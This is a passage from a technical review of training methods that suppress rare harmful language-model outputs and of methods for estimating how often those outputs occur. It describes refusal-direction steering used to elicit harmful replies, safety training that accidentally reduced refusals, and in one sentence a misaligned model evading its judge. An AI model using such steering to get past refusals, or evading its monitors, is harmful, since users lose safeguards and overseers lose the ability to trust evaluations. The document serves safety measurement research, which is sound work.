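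Real training steps are much smaller than the ones in the table, but many small steps add up to a similar distortion. Making a token ten times rarer takes about the same total change in the logits whether it starts at one in 1,000 or one in a million. Each tenfold reduction therefore distorts the harmless tokens about as much as the last, even though it removes less probability.

The softmax acts on one token at a time, so squeezing is mild when a reply is improbable only because it contains many moderately likely tokens. It is strong when a reply depends on one very unlikely token, such as an opening "Sure". Squeezing helps there because the most likely alternative is the start of a refusal. It may do harm later in the same reply because, after a compliant opening, the most likely next word is often harmful too, and pushing down one harmful word could raise another.

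### Evidence from preference training

Most evidence that negative updates can do damage comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). For each stored pair, DPO widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and the gap can widen while both responses become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named the fall in the preferred response's probability "likelihood displacement".

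They showed it with a very small task in which a model read a statement and replied with one token to say whether it agreed. They briefly fine-tuned the model on the preferred token, then ran DPO on a single prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability. They attribute this to "No" and "Never" having similar internal representations, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the other's. This differs from squeezing because the probability can go to a token that was unlikely at the start.

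The same thing happened in safety training when Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two responses had the most similar representations prevented the drop. Adding ordinary training on the preferred responses was less effective, which is a reason for caution about RePULSe, because its reward loss has a similar balancing role.

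Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested a remedy aimed at squeezing. They multiply the rejected response's part of the loss by a gate,

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−50 · (s − 0.1)))

where s is the geometric mean of the response's token probabilities. At s = 0.2 the gate is almost fully open, at 0.1 it halves the push, and near zero it leaves less than 1%. The table gives the changes in log-probability for a model with 410 million parameters. DPO-Shift is an earlier method that weakens the push on all rejected responses by the same factor.

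| Method | Preferred responses | Rejected responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | −10.6 | −25.4 | −25.1 |
| DPO with the gate | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

A change of −11.9 means the preferred responses became about 150,000 times less likely. The gate prevented this but also narrowed the gap between preferred and rejected responses. Weakening the push uniformly, which is comparable to lowering α in RePULSe, barely helped.

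Mouiche and Bahi repeated the test on four models and two datasets, and the preferred responses gained probability with the gate in all eight combinations. But the original problem varied greatly. For LLaMA-7B, plain DPO changed the preferred responses by only −0.06 on one dataset and by +1.13 on the other. The gate also keeps the training signal for the preferred response strong for longer, so weaker suppression may not account for all the improvement. There is little evidence that the gated models write better replies. AI judges favoured them in 52% to 69% of comparisons, using 30 prompts.

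DPO's updates automatically shrink as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses grows. According to *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, this reduction is often too weak to prevent squeezing when the two responses are easy to tell apart. By contrast, RePULSe with the threshold target pushes down a bad output at full strength however rare the output becomes.

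### Can a gate be reconciled with RePULSe?

Gating conflicts only partly with RePULSe, which is designed to keep a strong push on unlikely replies. The gate weakens the push when the geometric mean of a reply's token probabilities is low, while RePULSe targets replies whose total probability is low. A 100-token reply with a probability of one in a million has a geometric mean of 0.87 per token, so the gate would stay open. A 20-token reply would have to fall to a probability of 10⁻²⁰ before the gate halved the push.

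For the same reason, this gate would offer little protection against squeezing at a single rare token, because the likely tokens around it would keep the average high. Mouiche and Bahi also tried a version based on the tenth percentile of the token probabilities, but that would also miss a single rare token among a hundred. A separate gate for every token would catch it but, like the unlikelihood loss, would weaken the push on the unlikely "Sure", the token that most needs suppressing. Targeted negative training avoids this dilemma by specifying where the removed probability should go, if someone can mark the tokens at fault.

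### Evidence from reinforcement learning

RePULSe combines its push-down term with reinforcement learning, so experiments on negative updates in reinforcement learning are closer to its setup. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied GRPO, a relative of RLOO that samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

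They gave mathematics questions to three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and sampled eight answers to each. They kept only the questions that had both correct and incorrect answers. For each question, they started from the original model, made one GRPO update, and measured how much the log-probability of the correct answers changed. They then repeated the update with all the negative weights set to zero.

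With normal GRPO, many correct answers became only slightly more likely, and for one model a significant portion became less likely. Without the negative weights on wrong answers, the gains were much larger, and several times as large for many questions. The worst cases tended to involve wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format. GRPO penalises every token of such an answer, including reasoning it shares with correct answers.

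Yet a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained without the negative updates scored 1.3% lower on average after full training. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most affected the correct answers. The wrong answers in these experiments were ordinary samples from the model itself, so the results are more about tokens that wrong and correct answers share than about rare outputs.

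Harmful and acceptable replies share tokens in RePULSe as well. The SmolLM sampler's harmful answer about stealing a friend's car opened with "What a great question!", and the main model used the same opening before sidestepping a request about cryptocurrency. Training against the sampler's answer therefore pushes down a phrase that also appears in an acceptable reply. Even so, the main model still used the phrase near the end of training.

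The squeezing that occurs in a single update may also not build up over a whole training run. In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined this by collecting the finished model's responses to held-out prompts. They then used saved checkpoints to calculate whether the positive and negative parts of each update made those responses more or less likely.

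When training used only negative updates, they steadily moved the model towards its final responses, as expected if they determined where the probability went. In PPO and GRPO, the positive updates moved the model towards its final responses and the negative ones moved it away, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative updates in these methods help the model keep exploring alternatives.

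This is a reason not to extrapolate from one training step to a whole run. But PPO and GRPO apply negative updates to outputs the model has just produced, whereas RePULSe applies them to outputs found by a different model, many of which the main model would almost never produce.

### How the reward and the KL penalty offset the harm

In the simplified model with a free logit for every complete output, the reward loss and the push-down term together change the logit of output y by

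η · [p(y) · (R(y) − J + α) − α · σ(y)]

where R(y) is the output's return and J the average return. For a harmless output with almost no share of σ, the last part vanishes. The push-down term then works like a bonus of α points, and the factor p(y) gives most of the benefit to common outputs, which is the squeezing effect again.

The reward loss can counteract this if the common outputs earn low returns. At α = 0.1, the logit of a harmless output still falls if its return is more than 0.1 points below average, but at α = 1 the return must be more than a full point below. If several harmless outputs earn the same reward, though, the reward loss doesn't keep them in balance.

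The KL penalty counteracts this squeezing. When a common output grows beyond its original share, the penalty lowers its return and raises the return of outputs that have become less likely. We can measure this effect by treating the four tokens above as four complete replies. The three harmless replies have equal rewards, and the first column of probabilities in that table gives the starting model's probabilities. Squeezing has already brought the harmless replies' probabilities to 0.939, 0.054 and 0.007. With α = 0.1 and the threshold target, the next step changes their logits by the following amounts, in units of η.

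| Reply | No penalty | λ = 0.2 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | +0.094 | +0.073 | −0.120 |
| Second | +0.005 | +0.024 | +0.190 |
| Third | +0.001 | +0.004 | +0.030 |

At λ = 2, the value used in the Llama experiment, the penalty is already undoing the distortion. At λ = 0.2, the value used in the SmolLM experiment, the most likely reply is still gaining probability relative to the others, though more slowly than without a penalty. The third reply recovers slowly even at λ = 2 because its update is scaled by its own small probability.

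Under the exponential target, the distortion should eventually disappear, because the combined objective has an optimum where any two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio they had in the starting model. Squeezing would be a temporary effect of the path training takes. Under the threshold target, the push never fades, so it can keep the harmless outputs out of balance for as long as training lasts.

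In RePULSe's toy experiment, training without a KL penalty produced repetitive phrases, and a strong penalty prevented them. This fits the account but does not prove it, because ordinary reinforcement learning without a penalty can also make outputs less varied. Zhao and colleagues attribute the repetition to the toxicity classifier and the missing penalty.

### When the sampler finds nothing bad

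The importance weights create a separate risk. They always sum to one, and the exponential target gives every output a positive weight, so each prompt receives a total push of α even when none of the sampler's outputs is bad.

Suppose the sampler answers a harmful request with five refusals, which score 2.0, 1.9, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.5. If each refusal is equally likely under both models, the weights depend only on the rewards. At β = 10, the last refusal receives 89% of the push only because it scores slightly lower than the others.

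The main model may then become less likely to refuse. If its own replies to the request are also refusals with similar scores, the reward loss gives them weights near zero, and only the KL penalty counteracts the drop in refusals. The safety experiment by Razin and colleagues shows that negative updates can in bad cases move probability from refusals to harmful replies. Nobody has shown that this happens in RePULSe.

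The danger depends on how the sampler's outputs differ from the main model's. If the two models were identical and every reply had the same reward, the pushes would cancel out over many batches, because ∇ log p averages to zero over a model's own outputs. If the sampler has learned to write clumsy but harmless text, the pushes mostly discourage clumsy writing. Training does harm when the sampler writes acceptable replies in a recognisable style, because it then steadily suppresses that style. This would get worse if the sampler collapsed onto a single output.

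The threshold target avoids this problem. If no output for a prompt falls below the threshold, all the weights are zero and nothing is pushed down, but the sampler also learns nothing from that prompt. A developer could combine the two by training the sampler on the exponential target and skipping the push-down term when no output scores below a fixed threshold.

### What happened in RePULSe's own training

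Zhao and colleagues tested different values of α and an alternative push-down loss. The risks of squeezing, likelihood displacement and pushing down harmless samples are inferred from other training methods or from the formulas.

The different loss was the REINFORCE version described earlier, which taught the main model to write outputs that were bad but not the worst. It failed because of its baseline, the average reward of the bad samples. In ordinary REINFORCE the choice of baseline is harmless, again because ∇ log p averages to zero over the model's own outputs. Over samples from σ, it averages to a direction that makes bad outputs more likely, so the baseline determines how strongly training pushes against them.

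If r̄ is the average reward of the bad samples and b is any other baseline, the weight on a sample is

r(y) − b = (r(y) − r̄) − (b − r̄)

The first part is the failed loss. Its weights sum to zero, so it only moves probability from the worst samples to the less bad ones. The second part pushes every sample down equally, with strength b − r̄. The earlier samples scored −8, −8, −8 and −4. With b = 3, a typical score for the main model's replies, their weights are −11, −11, −11 and −7, so all four become less likely.

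Zhao and colleagues also tried setting b to the main model's average reward on the same prompt. This partly protects against pushing down harmless samples, because a sample that scores above that average becomes more likely instead of less. In preliminary tests it performed about as well as plain gradient ascent, which suggests that good outputs were seldom pushed down much in these experiments. They expected this, since high-reward outputs get low weights. But that reasoning holds only when the same set also contains low-reward outputs, which a sampler for a better-trained model might often fail to find.

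Values of α above about 0.2 usually reduce return too much. When Zhao and colleagues changed α during training, only the final value mattered much, provided the early values were moderate enough not to produce what they call "degenerate policies". So too strong a push can ruin a model early in training, and lowering α later may not repair it. Gradually raising or lowering α did not improve the trade-off, and neither did gradually changing β.

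Average return is an indirect check on squeezing, because it includes the KL penalty. If the starting probabilities in the four-reply example were the best possible ones, the distortion after three steps would lower the return by 0.36 points at λ = 2, but by only 0.036 at λ = 0.2. Squeezing would therefore have been much easier to detect in the Llama experiment than in the SmolLM one. In the low-failure part of the frontier, RePULSe produced fewer bad outputs than the other methods at the same return in both experiments, so any damage from squeezing did not cancel the benefit there. It might do so with a weaker penalty or a larger α.

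## How can one tell that rare harmful outputs have become rarer?

The simplest test is to draw many outputs and count the bad ones. If the main model produces a bad output with probability P, the chance that n independent outputs contain none is (1 − P)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when P is about 3/n. A developer who finds no bad outputs among n can be 95% confident that P is below 3/n. For 50,000 outputs, the size of one SmolLM test, this limit is 0.00006, so even finding no bad outputs could not show that P is as low as one in a million.

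The formula assumes that the outputs are independent, but Zhao and colleagues drew five SmolLM outputs for each of 10,000 prompts. If most failures came from a few prompts that nearly always fail, the four extra outputs per prompt would add little information, and the limit would be closer to 3/10,000. For any single prompt, five acceptable outputs rule out only failure rates above 45%.

Comparing two models takes even more outputs. Suppose training halves a failure rate of one in a million. To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 47 million outputs from each model. Yang and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of one in a billion with a standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion ordinary outputs.

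### Asking the same question 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues also sampled 10,000 replies to each of their 313 harmful requests. The requests come from StrongREJECT, a standard safety test, and contain no jailbreaks. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful reply, beside the results for a single reply generated by choosing the most probable token at each step.

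| Model | Single reply | 10,000 random replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

More sampling also changed which model looked safer. With few replies per request, Llama-3.1-8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 replies per request. Comparing a model before and after training could be just as misleading if the test samples few replies.

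With this many replies, even a very accurate judge can distort the result. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, a model that never wrote anything harmful would still appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The Olmo result suggests that the judge is more accurate than this. Olmo produced at least one flagged reply for only 17.9% of requests, which implies an average of at most about two false alarms per 100,000 of its replies. At the same rate, false alarms could explain at most about 18 of Llama-3.1-8B's 74 percentage points.

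### Measuring with a steered model

Angell and colleagues avoid drawing 10,000 replies per request by sampling from an unsafe version of the model and correcting the estimate with importance weights. To make the unsafe version, they average the model's activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with refusal. They then remove part of that direction from the activations at every layer during generation, which makes harmful replies more common without any training.

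If the steering is too strong, the unsafe version writes replies that the original would almost never write, and the weights become very uneven. Angell and colleagues limit this by mixing in the original model's next-token probabilities, or by letting the original model take over after the first few tokens. After the switch, both models assign the same probability to each token, so the rest of the reply doesn't make the weights more uneven. The switch should help most when the first few words largely determine whether the model will comply.

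The researchers chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point on 10% of the requests, then used those settings for all of them. To estimate a request's failure probability, they averaged the importance weights of the unsafe version's replies, counting harmless replies as zero. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions.

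The accuracy check leaves out every request for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. For Olmo-3-7B, that excludes about 257 of the 313 requests, the ones with the rarest failures. Some of the included comparisons are also imprecise, because when exactly one of the 10,000 replies is harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true probability runs from about 0.0000025 to 0.00056.

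The lowest estimates are too low to check by counting failures. For a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the method gave Phi-4 a failure probability of 5 in a trillion. Ordinary sampling would need 200 billion replies, on average, to find one failure. The estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, which means the unsafe version had produced no harmful replies. When another model reworded the question, without trying to make it more effective, the highest estimates were 0.15% for Phi-4 and 14% for Qwen. A safety gain measured on one wording may therefore not hold for another. Angell and colleagues had more success using a random 30% of a large set of rewordings to forecast the worst failure rates across the whole set.

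### Training a sampler without seeing a failure

Steering requires examples of harmful requests, and choosing the settings requires some harmful replies. Iterative Unalignment, which Yang and colleagues published in September 2026, needs neither. It trains a copy of the model by changing its weights to increase

S(y) − c · D(y)

averaged over the copy's own outputs. S is a search signal that rises as the rare event becomes more likely. D adds up, over every position in the output, the KL divergence of the copy's next-token distribution from the original's. The strength c of this penalty rises when the importance weights become too uneven and falls when they are more even than necessary.

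For example, if the target is outputs that contain a rare word, S can be the log-probability of that word, averaged over all positions. S then has a useful gradient even if the word never appears. After training, the copy's weights stay fixed, and the estimate is calculated from new outputs that the copy generates.

The tests covered 319 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, in GPT-2 and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model. In most cases, the event was that a chosen token appeared in an output of 10 to 50 tokens. For these, Yang and colleagues could calculate reliable reference values by adding up the token's probability at every position before its first appearance. Every ordinary output contributes to this sum, even if the token never appears in it.

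For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, estimates from 128 outputs were typically within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeated tests. For events between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, ordinary sampling took at least 800 times as much computing time as this method, including the time to train the copy.

The advantage was smaller for more complex events. When three chosen words had to appear in a given order, the saving was 35-fold on the rarest event (about one in 800,000), compared with at most 11-fold when the words could appear in any order. Training a sampler is wasteful for common events. On an ordered sequence with probability 0.26%, the method took about 59 times as much computing time as counting.

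The test closest to harmful text used a profanity classifier that adds up a fixed weight for each token. With GPT-2, estimating the chance of a score above 0.999 took 64 outputs instead of about 35,000, not counting training. But this classifier is easy to turn into a search signal, unlike a reward model. A developer might use the probability that a reply opens with "Sure" as the signal, but would then tend to miss harmful replies that open differently. Yang and colleagues warn that a signal must not leave out part of the event being estimated, though it can safely include harmless outputs.

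### Measuring without a trained sampler

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts a method from physics that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The method generates many replies in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished ones into groups. It then copies replies in small groups and drops some in large ones, so that each group has about the same number of continuations. Each reply carries a weight, and the copying and dropping don't change the total weight of any group.

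Suppose 98 of 100 unfinished replies have begun to refuse and two have begun to comply. The computer continues 50 of each kind, giving each refusal a weight of 0.0196 and each compliant reply a weight of 0.0004. If ten compliant replies and no refusals turn out harmful, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0004, or 0.4%. The estimate is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it vary more. The best results came from grouping unfinished replies by the model's internal activations at first and by their harmfulness scores later.

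In one test, a 33-million-parameter model wrote short stories, and about one in 80,000 was toxic. With 14,336 samples per run, the best configuration gave an average estimate of 1.29 per 100,000, close to the reference value of 1.24. However, the standard deviation across runs was 2.00, larger than the estimate. Ordinary sampling of the same size would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, and it would need only about 2.2 times as many samples to match the method's precision. Grouping by the toxicity score alone did worse than ordinary sampling. The steering method of Angell and colleagues (standard deviation 3.7) and the 2024 twisted sequential Monte Carlo method of Zhao et al. (4.3) also did worse.

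The researchers also tested Llama-3.1-8B on requests from three categories of harm, with five runs of 1,024 samples each. Weighted Ensemble came closer than the other two methods to the reference values of 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%. But at those rates, 1,024 ordinary replies would contain about 27, 39 and 3 harmful ones, so this test provides little evidence about failures too rare to count.

Steering and weight changes require access to the model itself. For models available only as a service, *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that varies the prompt instead of the output. RareTrap draws random prompts from a fixed distribution and keeps those with the most extreme replies. It then makes small random changes to these prompts, keeps the changed versions whose replies still meet the current threshold,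 and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If the search keeps the top tenth of prompts three times and 20% of the last group passes the final threshold, the estimated probability of a reply that extreme is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 0.02%.

With as few as 200 evaluations, RareTrap estimated how often ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessively long replies, and how often the open models gave repetitive ones. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and Eshra and colleagues caution against reading them as failure rates in actual use. RareTrap also tests only one fixed reply per prompt, made of the most probable tokens, so it can find prompts that reliably cause a failure but not a harmful reply that a prompt produces once in a million tries.

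### How a measuring sampler goes wrong

Suppose a model gives instructions for theft with probability one in a million and dangerous medical advice with probability nine in a million. A sampler writes theft instructions in half of its draws but medical advice in only one draw in a million. If each test uses 1,000 draws, about 999 in 1,000 tests will contain no medical advice. These tests estimate the rate of harmful outputs at one in a million with a standard error of 3%, which looks precise but is a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining test, one piece of medical advice gets an importance weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.9%, which is 900 times the true rate. The estimates are correct on average, but a developer will probably run only one test.

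The usual warning signs don't work here. The effective share of the weights will look healthy because it depends only on the outputs the sampler produced. Yang and colleagues make the same point about the measure they use to adjust their training penalty.

Liu, Didier and colleagues showed this kind of underestimate by widening the definition of a toxic story after drawing the samples. The table gives estimates per 100,000 stories for one prompt. A higher score means a more toxic story.

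| Minimum toxicity score | Ordinary sampling | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Steered model | Weighted Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 12.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 11.3 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

Both samplers did well on the event they were built to find. After the definition of toxicity was widened, they missed about 60% of the total because they seldom produced stories that were toxic only under the wider definition.

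An importance-weighted estimate is still useful evidence that a model fails. An unbiased estimate that is never negative exceeds 20 times the true value at most 5% of the time, so dividing it by 20 gives a 95% lower limit on the failure rate. The estimate gives no comparable upper limit, because the sampler may have missed almost all of the harmful outputs. A developer who wants an upper limit must go back to counting failures among ordinary outputs or rely on some special structure in the event, as with the token probabilities in the tests of Iterative Unalignment.

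Relying on search to find rare outputs has been a weakness since early work on this problem. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied small models that always choose the most probable token, and estimated how often a random input would make a model produce a particular token. Methods that searched for such inputs often gave an estimate of zero when they found none. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolating into its tail, which requires no example of the rare output. Searching was more accurate overall, but extrapolation could in principle detect failures that no search would find.

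### Scoring the estimates

Which estimator looks best depends on how one scores its errors. The table compares three common error measures for an estimate P̂ of a true probability P.

| Estimate | Squared relative error, (P̂/P − 1)² | Error in powers of ten | Itakura–Saito loss, P/P̂ − ln(P/P̂) − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times too high | 81 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Ten times too low | 0.81 | 1 | 6.7 |
| Zero | 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

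Squared relative error is a poor measure for a safety test because it would rank a method that always returned zero above one that was usually right but overestimated tenfold in one test out of 50. Yang and colleagues instead report the error, in powers of ten, that 95% of estimates stay within.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. In their experiments on small models, their estimator usually did better when the two errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

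To find out whether training helped, a developer needs the ratio of the failure rates before and after training more than either rate itself. A sampler that misses 90% of failures both times still gives the correct ratio, but the ratio will be wrong if the share it misses changes.

### Why the training sampler should not be the only check

Training against a sampler is likely to change that share. In the example above, suppose RePULSe uses the sampler that finds theft instructions but almost never finds medical advice, and training makes the theft instructions 1,000 times rarer without affecting the medical advice. The failure rate measured with that sampler falls from one in a million to one in a billion, but the true rate falls only from ten in a million to about nine. If training also made the medical advice more common, the true rate could even rise while the measured one fell.

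This seems to be a concern in practice. Wu and Hilton note that models adversarially trained against the failures found by one search method often still have failures that another method can find.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by counting bad outputs in ordinary samples from the finished model, so their results do not depend on the sampler finding every kind of failure. That approach stops working at lower failure rates, where a developer would need a second sampler, preferably with a different starting point and search signal. The developer should fit this second sampler separately to the model before and after training, because a sampler fitted only to the old failures could miss new ones.

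Two samplers may still miss the same failures. For example, removing a model's tendency to refuse will not necessarily make confident but mistaken advice more common, because the model never refused to give it. Weighted Ensemble seems a useful additional check because it doesn't change the model's probabilities, but its efficiency gains so far are too small to make one-in-a-billion failures measurable.

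### Does a low reward mean harm?

Measuring whether harmful outputs have become rarer requires a test that can recognise them. In the two larger RePULSe experiments, the same reward model supplied the training reward, guided the sampler and determined which test outputs counted as bad. Only the toy experiment defined bad outputs separately, using a list of swear words.

False alarms can hide an improvement or create the appearance of one. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is harmful, another one in 10,000 is harmless nonsense, and the reward model scores both below the threshold. The measured failure rate will fall by about half if training makes the harmful replies 100 times rarer without affecting the nonsense, but also if training removes the nonsense without affecting the harmful replies. The second case is a real possibility for RePULSe, whose samplers often wrote nonsense in reply to harmless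 prompts.

The very low thresholds that Zhao and colleagues used exclude much of this nonsense, but also some harmful text. In the toxic-story test, lowering the minimum toxicity score from 5 to 3 multiplied the measured rate of toxic stories by 6.6. A fixed threshold can also reward trivial changes. In the Llama experiment, a dangerous reply no longer counts as bad if training raises its score from −7.1 to −6.9, though it may be just as dangerous. Reporting the failure rate at several thresholds would expose this problem.

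Another way to exclude nonsense is to score coherence separately. In their tests of flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues counted a reply only if a judge found that it showed the unwanted behaviour and was reasonably coherent. A developer could add the same condition to the sampler's target so that the sampler would produce less garbled text. This would not help with fluent, harmful replies that score well.

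The test counts a harmful output as a good reply if the reward model gives it a high score, as it might for a polite, confident answer that recommends the wrong dose of a medicine. The sampler isn't trained to produce such an answer, the push-down term barely lowers its probability, and the ordinary reward term may make it more common. Neither a better sampler nor a larger test with the same reward model would solve this.

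People could read a random selection of high-scoring replies, but the 3/n limit applies here too. If they find no harm in 3,000 replies, they can conclude only that fewer than about one in 1,000 is harmful. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take three million replies. A more efficient method would be to score a much larger set with a second judge, trained on different data, and have people read the replies on which the two judges disagree. This could find harms that one judge misses, but not harms that both miss. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that the judge fails to detect at all.
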